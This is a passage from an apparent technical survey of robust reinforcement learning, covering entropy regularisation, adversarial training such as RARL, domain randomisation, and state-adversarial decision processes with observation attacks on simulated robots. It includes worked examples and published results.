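Some robust problems are ordinary problems with a penalty, or regulariser, in the objective. The delivery robot is an example. After action A, moving 0.2 of probability from survival to breakdown lowers the expected next value by $0.2V$, so the robust equation for A is

$$V = 10 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,V - 0.18\,V .$$

The last term is a penalty added to the ordinary Bellman equation. For B it is only $0.018V$. With more than two outcomes, the penalty is $\gamma\sigma$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values, provided the nominal probability of the best outcome is at least $\sigma$.

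If the reward is uncertain instead, the penalty depends only on the policy. When the rewards of the actions in a state are wrong by a vector of length at most $\alpha$, the worst case lowers the expected reward by $\alpha\|\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\|_2$. This penalty is $\alpha$ for a policy that always takes the same action and $\alpha/2$ for one that chooses evenly among four. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization*, developed this equivalence for both rewards and transitions. Their regulariser for transitions depends on the value function, as the robot's does.

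Many algorithms, including soft actor-critic, reward policies for being random. They add $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,s)\log\pi(a\,|\,s)$, to the reward. The entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and $\log A$ for one that chooses evenly among $A$ actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective is equivalent to a worst case over a set of rewards. For wrong transitions, they proved only a lower bound.

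Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to the entropy of the distribution $d^\pi$ of states that the policy visits. For every policy,

$$\min_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r] = \mathbb E_\pi[r] + \alpha\big(\mathcal H(d^\pi) - \log S\big) - \epsilon .$$

The adversary has a budget $\epsilon$ for lowering the reward, and $\alpha$ determines how it may distribute the reductions across states. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it can lower the reward by at most $\epsilon$ in any state. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the average reduction over all states has to be at most $\epsilon$, so with 100 states and a budget of 0.5, the adversary could lower the reward in a single state by 50. A policy that spreads its visits over many states loses less to such an attack.

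The equality is exact, but the set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ depends on the policy, so setting $\alpha$ does not fix one set of rewards against which to compare all policies. The budget $\epsilon$ does not affect which policy is best, because it subtracts the same amount from each.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no such equality is possible for wrong transitions. If the reward is the same in every state, the return is the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so the penalty must be zero. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions does not change with the reward, so it would have to be zero for every other reward too. This rules out every form of entropy bonus, but not the robot's penalty of $0.18V$, because $V$ depends on the reward. State entropy still gives a lower bound on the worst-case return for certain sets of transitions, but the bound may be loose,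 and it requires positive rewards because it involves the logarithm of the reward.

Entropy can nonetheless help in practice. Ashlag and colleagues trained policies on an empty grid, then blocked the way with a large, randomly placed wall. Policies trained with state entropy and some policy entropy reached the goal clearly more often than those trained with policy entropy alone or neither. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, policy entropy alone did slightly better. In a simulated puck-pushing task, state entropy helped much less when the learner had few runs to estimate it from. The error in this estimate shrinks slowly when the state has many variables. With eight variables, halving it takes about 256 times as many runs, while halving the error in the estimated return takes four times as many. Ashlag and colleagues also proved that either kind of entropy bonus can make the average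 return over a policy's worst runs arbitrarily lower, because neither bonus favours policies with predictable returns.

### A guaranteed return is not stability

If the real transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty set, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's expected return. Iyengar notes that replacing the minimum over the set with a maximum gives an upper bound on any policy's expected return. The small-gain theorem and H-infinity design instead limit how strongly the plant responds to a disturbance.

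A robust policy can therefore be unstable even when the model is perfect. If the uncertainty set for the balancing robot contains only its exact equations, the robust problem is the same as the ordinary Markov decision problem. With a discount factor of 0.6, the optimal policy for that problem lets the robot fall.

The delivery robot shows the same problem with real uncertainty. Action B has a guaranteed return of 42.1, but at its worst survival rate of 0.9 the robot has only a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 steps. If we add an action C that gives a reward of 4 per step and never causes a breakdown, its value is 40. The robust policy therefore still chooses B, and the robot will eventually break down, although it could have run forever with C. A penalty of 5 for breaking down, or a discount of 0.95, would make C the robust choice here, but the penalty or discount needed depends on the plant's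 rewards and survival rates.

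## Training against disturbances: adversaries and randomised simulators

When a plant has too many states to compute the exact worst case, deep reinforcement learning offers two substitutes. In adversarial training, a second policy learns to disturb the plant while the first learns to control it despite the disturbances. In domain randomisation, the policy trains on many randomly altered versions of the simulator. Both methods need a simulator that the designer can alter, and neither produces a proof of robustness.

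### A disturbance player taken from H-infinity control

Morimoto and Doya brought the imaginary opponent of H-infinity design into reinforcement learning. Their paper (journal version 2005) is also called *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, like the later survey by Moos and colleagues. They started from the small-gain argument that a modelling error acts on the plant like an outside push. Because this push depends on what the plant is doing, it can be strongly correlated over time, so independent Gaussian noise may be a poor stand-in for it. Morimoto and Doya therefore let a learner choose the push $w$. In discrete time, their objective is

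$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \eta^2 w_t^2\big) .$$

As in H-infinity design, the disturber incurs a penalty for each push, here $\eta^2 w_t^2$. When $\eta$ is very large, the game reduces to the ordinary problem. If $\eta$ is too small, the game has no solution, because the disturber always gains by pushing harder.

Three components learn together. A critic estimates the total, an actor chooses the control signal, and a disturber chooses the push. The actor and the disturber both add small random variations to their outputs. If the result is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards the variation it has just tried and the disturber shifts away from its own. If the result is worse, each does the opposite.

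Morimoto and Doya first trained policies on a linearised pendulum, and these came close to the exact solution given by Riccati equations. Training started from a stabilising controller designed in advance. They then trained a robust policy and a standard one to swing up a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust policy still swung the pendulum up. On the original pendulum, the standard policy needed fewer swings than the robust one.

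The discount loosens the connection with H-infinity control, because a finite discounted total still allows the loop to diverge slowly.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks on simulated walking and swimming robots. Their method, RARL, trains a protagonist, which does the task, and an adversary, which applies forces at points chosen by the designer, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward is minus the protagonist's. Training goes as follows:

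1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run both policies together in the simulator, use the recorded rewards to improve the protagonist, and repeat this a set number of times.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed. Collect new runs, use them to improve the adversary, and again repeat.
4. Return to step 2 until the set number of rounds is complete, then keep the protagonist.

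Pinto and colleagues made the updates with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The adversary incurs no penalty for its pushes, but the designer limits their size. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. If the limit is too high, the protagonist can never do the task and learns nothing.

The adversary learned sensible attacks. When a pole was balanced on a fast-moving cart, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that it would fall unless the cart sped up further. Pushing backwards would have been less effective, because the protagonist could have slowed the cart.

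Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies per task from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by TRPO alone. Even with no disturbance, RARL had a higher average reward on the four harder tasks. The gap between the best single policies was smaller. RARL's best policy scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on the hopper and the swimmer. The RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the torso's mass or the friction was changed after training, although neither had varied during training. On HalfCheetah and the hopper, this held for most combinations of mass and friction.

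The reasoning behind this test is that a wrong mass or friction coefficient is equivalent to some extra force, but that force can exceed the adversary's limit. With $k = 0.384$, the balancing robot's tilt is multiplied by 0.816 at each step. If an adversary can add at most 0.5 degrees of tilt per step, a robot that starts upright never tilts by more than about 2.7 degrees. But if the motors deliver only half of each command, the tilt grows by 0.8% per step and the robot eventually falls. The error from weak motors grows with the tilt, so no fixed limit can cover it. In Morimoto and Doya's game, the disturber can match this error because larger pushes are penalised more but still allowed.

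### Perturbing the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two problems in which the adversary interferes with the action. Each has one parameter, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1:

- In the probabilistic version, the plant receives the policy's action $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$ with probability $\alpha$.
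- In the noisy version, the plant receives the mixture $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$ at every step.

Suppose the balancing robot's motors can push between −5 and 5, the policy commands −1 to correct a tilt of 1 degree, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The adversary chooses 5. In the probabilistic version, the motors deliver −1 on about nine steps in ten and 5 on the rest. In the noisy version, they deliver −0.4 on every step. The average push is −0.4 in both, but the probabilistic version resembles an occasional shove, while the noisy version resembles a steady load. Tessler and colleagues compare the noisy version to a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected.

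The probabilistic version is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, and much of the theory of those processes therefore applies to it. Some deterministic policy is optimal, it doesn't matter which player commits first, and an algorithm that alternates between the players converges. The algorithm finds the best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary part of the way towards its best one-step reply.

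In the noisy version, the best policy may have to be random. For example, suppose a robot can pass a post on either side. Steering ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the reward is the square of the steering actually carried out, and $\alpha = 0.5$. An adversary that knows the policy can cancel any fixed choice by steering equally hard the other way, leaving a reward of zero. If the robot picks −1 or 1 by a coin toss that the adversary cannot see, its expected reward is at least 0.25. Tessler and colleagues have no convergence proof for the alternating algorithm in this version and call it a heuristic, and with neural networks it is a heuristic in both versions.

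Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on the hopper, testing the policies on masses that had not occurred in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, but the noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in settings could alter its results radically. With the settings fixed, both versions beat the ordinary algorithm in most of the other tasks, even without perturbation. The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training on a pendulum, the simplest task. They suggest that the settings chosen on the hopper did not suit the pendulum or that the adversary was too strong.

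With either version, a designer needs to choose only $\alpha$ and does not have to specify a set of models. Tessler and colleagues consider this a major advantage but also a restriction, because $\alpha$ determines the set and many worst cases lie outside it.

### When the adversary learns too fast

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied RARL on linear systems with a quadratic cost, where control theory gives the exact solution. They found that greedy alternation, in which the players take turns improving against a fixed opponent, can easily destabilise the system.

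The balancing robot shows how this can happen. Let each step cost $x_t^2 + 100\,u_t^2$, and charge the adversary $225\,w_t^2$ for its push. With $u_t = -k x_t$ and $w_t = l x_t$, the loop is

$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k + l)\,x_t .$$

The solution of the game is $k \approx 0.68$ and $l \approx 0.30$, at which the tilt shrinks to 0.82 of its previous value at each step. Suppose instead that the protagonist first trains without an opponent and reaches its optimum of $k = 0.384$. When the adversary then trains, its score rises without limit as $l$ approaches 0.184, the value at which the loop stops being stable. If $l$ reaches 0.30, the adversary's value in the solution, the tilt grows by about 12% per step. The robot then falls, even though the two solution policies are stable together, because the protagonist has not yet raised $k$ to 0.68.

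The remedy is a double loop, which *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes and uses as part of a method for structured uncertainty. The inner loop trains the adversary until it is the worst one for the current protagonist. The outer loop then changes the protagonist by one step, and the inner loop starts again. In the example, a worst adversary exists only for $k$ between about 0.62 and 1.32, so training has to start in that range. At $k = 1$, the worst adversary has $l = 0.19$. As the protagonist lowers $k$ in small steps and the adversary retrains after each one, they reach $k = 0.68$ and $l = 0.30$, and the control loop remains stable throughout.

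The double loop has stability and convergence guarantees for linear plants. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the analysis, praised it for keeping the controller robustly stabilising during learning, but noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The engineer must also supply a starting controller that already withstands its worst adversary, which is much of what robust design is meant to produce.

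With neural networks there is no such guarantee. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that the solution can be prohibitively hard to find, because the return is neither convex in one player's parameters nor concave in the other's. Training the players alternately is a way round this difficulty. Performance fell when Tessler and colleagues trained the adversary more than the protagonist, although in theory this should make no difference in the probabilistic version. They could not tell whether the adversary was too strong or the protagonist had had too few updates. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the variants of RARL did poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the protagonist to recover. Results improved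 when each player trained against an average of its opponent's past behaviour and the adversary's reward was no longer purely the opposite of the protagonist's.

The double loop can avoid these failures, even though it trains the adversary until it stops improving, because it starts from a protagonist that can withstand that adversary. A network with random starting parameters usually can't, and if it fails whatever actions it takes, its rewards contain little information about how to improve.

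An adversary can also be too weak. If it gets stuck in a poor strategy, the protagonist's return against it is higher than the true worst case, and nothing in training reveals the difference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) therefore trains new adversaries against each finished policy, from ten random starts. Policies trained by RARL against a single adversary handled random noise on their actions fairly well, but the paper's method, which trains against a group of adversaries, did better against the new ones. One variant did badly even against an adversary from its own training group. Because the test uses only ten new adversaries, a policy that does well against all of them may still fail against another.

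### An average over simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy without a learned adversary. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and the simulator draws values from these ranges at the start of each run. Training maximises the policy's average return across these runs.

Average reward can favour a policy that fails completely in some simulators. Suppose a simulator draws one of 20 floors with equal probability, and only one floor is icy. Policy A earns 100 on every ordinary floor but falls on the ice and earns nothing, so it averages 95. Policy B walks more carefully and earns 90 everywhere.

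| | Average over all 20 floors | Average over the worst 2 | Worst floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Policy B | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Domain randomisation selects A, and a worst-case objective selects B. The middle column shows a compromise called conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. In this example it selects B whenever the fraction is below one half. Pinto and colleagues aim to optimise this average, but they set a limit on the adversary's force instead of choosing the fraction. A higher limit allows a stronger adversary, so the protagonist trains on worse outcomes.

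The average also depends on how often the designer includes each condition. If ice came up in more than 10% of the runs, B would have the higher average. That frequency is usually a guess at how often the condition occurs in the real world, or a setting that made training work.

When Venkataraman and Seiler scaled the inputs of Doyle's plant at random, the penalty for an unstable loop was so large that the average behaved more like a worst case. Many simulated tasks, however, cap the penalty by ending the run when the robot falls. If a task pays 1 for each upright step and lasts 250 steps, a policy that falls at once on 2% of the draws loses only 5 points on average, and a slightly higher reward on the other draws can make up for that.

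Randomising a parameter such as mass has an advantage over using an adversary that acts at every step, because the parameter usually stays fixed throughout a run, as it does in a real machine. This avoids the extra caution of a rectangular set and lets a policy with memory adapt.

Random forces are less efficient than an adversary at finding rare failures. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that recent policies for four-legged robots train against forces drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the robot is doing. Suppose a robot falls only if pushed from within a particular 10-degree range of directions during a particular tenth of its stride. A random push meets both conditions about once in 360 attempts, whereas an adversary that observes the robot can learn to meet them every time.

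### Does robustness carry over from one disturbance to another?

A designer who trains against pushes hopes that the policy will also cope with a wrong mass, a worn motor or a noisy sensor. Few experiments test this directly. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simulated tasks for comparing classical and learned controllers, with a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors. The simulator can disturb the control signal, the measurements, the physical parameters and the external forces. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) uses the same cart-pole for a wider comparison. Both papers include RAP, a version of RARL with a population of adversaries.

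| Source | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | adversarial forces on the body | changed mass and friction | better than ordinary training |
| Tessler and colleagues | adversarial actions | changed mass, random actions | better in most tasks, not on the pendulum |
| Yuan and colleagues | RAP, adversarial control input | noise on the control input | robust |
| Yuan and colleagues | RAP, adversarial control input | changed pole length | less robust |
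| Yuan and colleagues | PPO with random pole lengths | changed pole length | better than plain PPO |
| Glossop | RARL and RAP | five shapes of disturbance on forces, actions and observations | plain PPO best overall |

Pinto and colleagues' policies stayed robust when the mass changed, while RAP did much less well when the pole length changed. This may be because of where the adversary pushed. A force on the pendulum itself can imitate much of the effect of extra mass. In the cart-pole, the control input pushes only the cart, but a change in pole length alters the motion of both the cart and the pole. A single force on the cart generally cannot reproduce both changes, so training against the adversary could not expose the policy to the effects of a longer pole. This explanation is unproven because the two experiments also differ in their tasks and algorithms.

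Yuan and colleagues also tested a linear quadratic regulator and a predictive controller that corrects its model from data. Both seemed less affected by a wrong pole length than the learned policies without a model. The researchers suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise across similar plants.

Glossop's tests covered white noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse and two periodic waves. RARL had the highest reward under white noise on the actions, but PPO did best under steps on actions and observations, and tolerated action steps of up to about 5 newtons. Impulses on the observations hardly affected any method, even at very high values, because they lasted only two time steps, but the longer-lasting sawtooth waves on the observations soon made every method fail.

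The ranking may not be fully reliable because the score averages the cost over the steps completed. A controller that falls early can therefore score better than one that recovers slowly, and Glossop notes that SAC sometimes benefited from this. The tests also used one starting position and did not vary any physical parameters. Still, the results do not support the idea that training with an adversary brings general robustness.

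Glossop also trained PPO and RAP with white noise in the loop, which rarely helped and often hurt. Training PPO for up to two million steps did not fix this. Yuan and colleagues' random pole lengths did help, at least against changes in pole length. The difference fits the results on Doyle's plant, where random errors in the model prepared the controller for a model error but external noise did not.

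The *Robust Gymnasium* benchmark could in principle be used to test every method against every disturbance, but in the published experiments Gu and colleagues tested each method on only some of them. For example, they tested PPO and SAC with noise on observations and actions, and OMPO, a method built for changing dynamics, with varying gravity, wind and body shape. OMPO performed significantly worse than it did under stationary conditions. Among methods designed to respect safety limits, PCRPO scored higher on a walking task with disturbances than without them, whereas CRPO quickly got worse. Many of these experiments applied the same disturbance in training and testing, so they measure how well a method learns under a disturbance and cannot show whether its robustness carries over to conditions it was not trained on.

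### Developments up to 2026

Recent work has moved closer to the original H-infinity problem. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, treat quadrotor control as a game between a user who minimises the cost and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance. With a quadratic cost, this ratio is the square of a gain, but a trained adversary, like any finite set of tests, gives only a lower bound on the worst-case gain.

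*Taming the Adversary* uses domain randomisation as its non-adversarial baseline and tests policies on both external forces and wrong masses, so the evaluation now covers whether robustness to one carries over to the other. In September 2026, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* still listed unstable training, a hard joint optimisation problem and no explicit treatment of risk as reasons for a new version of RARL.

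## Robustness to wrong observations: the state-adversarial Markov decision process

The adversaries in the last two sections changed the plant, pushed it, or replaced part of the command. A faulty or hacked sensor gives the policy wrong observations without changing the plant. In 2017 several groups showed that input changes too small for a person to notice could make trained policies fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined this problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and most later work uses their definition.

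### The definition

A state-adversarial Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with one more ingredient, a set $B(s)$ of permitted readings for each state $s$. Each step goes as follows:

1. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and picks a reading $\hat s = \nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
2. The policy sees only $\hat s$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat s)$.
3. The plant moves from the true state $s$ to the next state with probability $P(s'\,|\,s,a)$.

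The adversary tries to minimise the return. Suppose a car navigates by GPS with an error of up to 2 metres. Then $B(s)$ contains every position within 2 metres of the true one, and if the policy steers the car to pass 1 metre from a wall, the car may hit it.

A partially observable decision process also has unreliable readings, but it fixes the probability of each reading in advance, so it cannot represent an adversary that studies the policy and then picks the most harmful reading. Zhang and colleagues still restrict the adversary by assuming that its choice depends only on the current state and that its rule never changes.

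The designer has to choose $B(s)$, just as a control engineer chooses an uncertainty set. Most experiments allow each state variable to be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead limit the combined size of all the errors in a run. If the combined size is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, a limit of 1 allows an error of about 0.03 at each of 1,000 steps, or a single error of 1 at one step. Robustness figures for the two kinds of limit are therefore not comparable.

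### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Once the policy is fixed, the adversary again faces an ordinary decision process, with readings instead of transition probabilities as its actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's return under the worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\,\big] ,$$

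and that repeated substitution converges to the solution, for the same reason as in a robust Markov decision process. The adversary gains nothing by choosing its readings at random.

Finding the best policy is much harder. In a robust Markov decision process, the policy knows the true state and can choose its action separately in each one. In a state-adversarial process, two different states can produce the same reading, and a policy without memory must then act the same way in both. A change that helps in one state may hurt in the other, so we can no longer improve the policy state by state.

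### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that has three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. In each state the policy can stay or move to the next one, and moving from $S_3$ leads back to $S_1$. Moving out of $S_1$ or staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$ earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state at any time.

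| Policy | Return from $S_1$ | from $S_2$ | from $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, otherwise stay (true readings) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, worst readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 at every step | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The policy in the first row is optimal when the readings are true. The adversary makes its every action wrong by reporting $S_2$ when the plant is in $S_1$ and $S_1$ when it is in any other state. The same method works against every deterministic policy that depends on the readings. The two deterministic policies that do not depend on them, "always stay" and "always move", both earn less from $S_1$ than the coin toss. So no deterministic policy matches or beats the coin toss from every starting state, as some deterministic policy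 always would in an ordinary decision process.

No random policy without memory is best from every starting state either. A policy earns 100 from $S_2$ only if it stays whatever the reading, and such a policy earns nothing from $S_1$. Because the adversary can send the same reading every time, a memoryless policy that uses its readings can do no better than one that ignores them. Of the policies that ignore them, the best from $S_1$ moves in about one step out of ten and earns 60.7, while the best from $S_2$ or $S_3$ never moves. The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

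Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would solve the problem. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same example to prove that it does not. Memory helps a great deal if the policy knows where it starts. From $S_1$, a policy that moves once and then always stays earns 100 regardless of its readings, and from $S_2$, a policy that always stays earns 100. But no policy can do both, because the adversary can send the same first reading from either state, and the right first action is to move in $S_1$ and to stay in $S_2$.

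If the designer specifies how likely each starting state is, an optimal policy with memory does exist, and Kaplowitz and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates it. They split each step into two halves, with only the adversary making a real choice in the first and only the policy in the second. This turns the problem into a kind of game for which a solver already existed. The algorithm handled small games with known answers and the Atari game Freeway, where it planned 12 steps ahead, compared with the thousand or so steps in a typical simulated robot task.

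### How much return wrong readings can cost

If the policy acts almost alike on every permitted reading, an adversary should have little power. Zhang and colleagues make this precise. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat s)$ over all states $s$ and all permitted readings $\hat s$, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward. Then the return from any state falls by at most

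$$\alpha D, \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max} .$$

The proof treats the policy under attack as a second policy, $\pi'(\cdot\,|\,s) = \pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s))$, that takes the true state as input and differs from $\pi$ by at most $D$ in any state. A theorem from constrained policy optimisation, a training method, bounds the difference between the returns of two such policies. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the different rewards that different actions earn in the same state, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for the different states those actions lead to later.

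The second part makes the constant very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is 19,802. The return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.005. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its action, a distance of 0.005 corresponds to a shift in the average action of about 1.3% of the noise's standard deviation. There is no particular reason to expect trained networks to be that insensitive.

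A more direct argument gives a lower limit. Imagine running the policy twice from the same state, once with true readings and once with false ones, and matching the random draws so that the two runs choose the same action as often as possible. At each step they part ways with probability at most $D$. Until then they earn the same rewards, and afterwards the run with false readings can lose at most everything still to come. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss is therefore at most

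$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma D)} .$$

At $D = 0.005$ this bound is 33, compared with 99 from the theorem. It stays below 100 for every $D$ under 1, but is already 92 at $D = 0.1$. No bound that uses only $D$ and $\gamma$ can be lower, because some tasks attain it, such as one that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wrong action and nothing afterwards. In many real tasks the plant recovers from a slightly wrong command, but a bound of this kind can't account for that because it contains no information about the plant.

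For a deterministic policy, both bounds are useless because the distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to the action. For small changes, the distance is then roughly proportional to the change in the action divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The largest change in the action distribution remains a common measure. For example, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses it at each state to analyze robustness to altered observations.

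### From the bound to a training penalty

Although the bound is too loose to guarantee much, it does suggest what to reduce during training. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty, or regulariser, on the change in the action between the true state and the worst permitted reading. They replace the total variation distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute and limits the distance from above: $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For a PPO policy whose actions are Gaussian, with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the penalty is

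$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big) ,$$

multiplied by a weight $\kappa$ that the designer chooses. For a deep Q-network, the penalty applies when a permitted reading would change which action has the highest estimated value, or come close to doing so.

The theorem takes the largest change over all states, but the penalty adds up the changes only at states that occurred in training. So a policy with a low penalty can still react sharply to a small error in a state it has never visited.

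The maximum inside the sum is awkward to compute. The natural method would be to start at the true state and follow the gradient towards readings that change the action more. But the change is zero at the true state, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero as well and the search never starts. Zhang and colleagues use two methods to avoid this:

- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from the true state. The reading it finds may not be the worst one, so it can underestimate the penalty.
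- Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simple upper and lower limits, and from these computes a number that the maximum cannot exceed. Training then reduces this number. An efficient relaxation takes only a constant factor more time than evaluating the change at a single reading.

For a policy $u = -kx$ with action noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and sensor errors of up to $\varepsilon$, the worst reading is off by the full $\varepsilon$, and the penalty at every state is $k^2\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2$. The penalty is lowest at $k = 0$, where the policy ignores its sensor and the balancing robot falls over. The reward has to keep $k$ away from zero, so $\kappa$ cannot be too large. Zhang and colleagues also mention a similar penalty that other researchers developed at about the same time, mainly to improve generalisation.

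### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested policies on simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper and a humanoid with 376 state variables. For the results in the table below, the adversary could alter each normalised variable by up to 0.075. Training with the penalty used Langevin dynamics.

| Task | Policy | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 |
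| Hopper | PPO with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | PPO with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise reduced the plain Hopper policy's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack, with errors no larger, reduced it by 77%. A designer who tested only with random noise would have concluded that the plain policies were already robust. The penalty nearly doubled Hopper's reward under attack, but it was still less than half the undisturbed reward. On the humanoid, the penalty prevented most of the loss from the attack and also raised the undisturbed reward.

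Two new attacks caused most of the harm. The maximal action difference attack searches for the reading that changes the action most. The robust Sarsa attack first learns the value of each action under the finished policy, then searches for the reading that leads to the least valuable action. Earlier attacks relied on value estimates left over from training, which often don't predict well what will hurt the policy.

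Attacking a policy during training was not enough on its own. PPO policies trained with an older attack on half of their steps earned only 174 on Hopper, even without an attack. The penalty also did better in video games. On Pong, an attack reduced a plain deep Q-network's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, but networks with the penalty still scored 21 under attack.

How much these figures matter depends on the source of the errors. An attacker who controls a camera feed can choose the worst reading at every step, while electrical noise in a sensor will almost never produce such a sequence by chance. A miscalibrated sensor falls between the two, because it makes the same error at every step and the policy cannot average it out.

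### Adversaries that learn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used the earlier theory to build a stronger attack. For a fixed policy, the worst adversary is the solution to an ordinary decision process, so reinforcement learning can search for it. They used PPO to train a neural network that chooses the observation errors, with the negative of the policy's reward as its own reward. This adversary doesn't need access to the policy's weights, because it treats the policy as part of the environment.

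On Ant, plain PPO scored 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 under random noise. The robust Sarsa attack cut the score to 268, and the learned adversary cut it to −872, which is negative because the robot walked in the wrong direction. A policy trained with the 2020 penalty scored 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under robust Sarsa and 2,511 under the learned adversary.

The 2021 paper also shows that a policy can be fragile for reasons unrelated to neural networks. In a small grid with a target and several traps, the optimal policy was a plain table of actions, yet an adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell repeatedly drove it into a trap. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give a similar example of two bridges across a valley, where the short, narrow bridge is better in clear weather but the long,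 wide one is safer in fog. Smoothing the policy's reactions does not address this weakness, because the policy has to choose a different route.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the policy and the adversary in turn, a method they call ATLA. While the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a partially observable problem, in which memory can help. In the grid, a policy with eight memory states avoided almost all the harm. For the robots, they used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. The table gives the lowest average reward over six types of attack.

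| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
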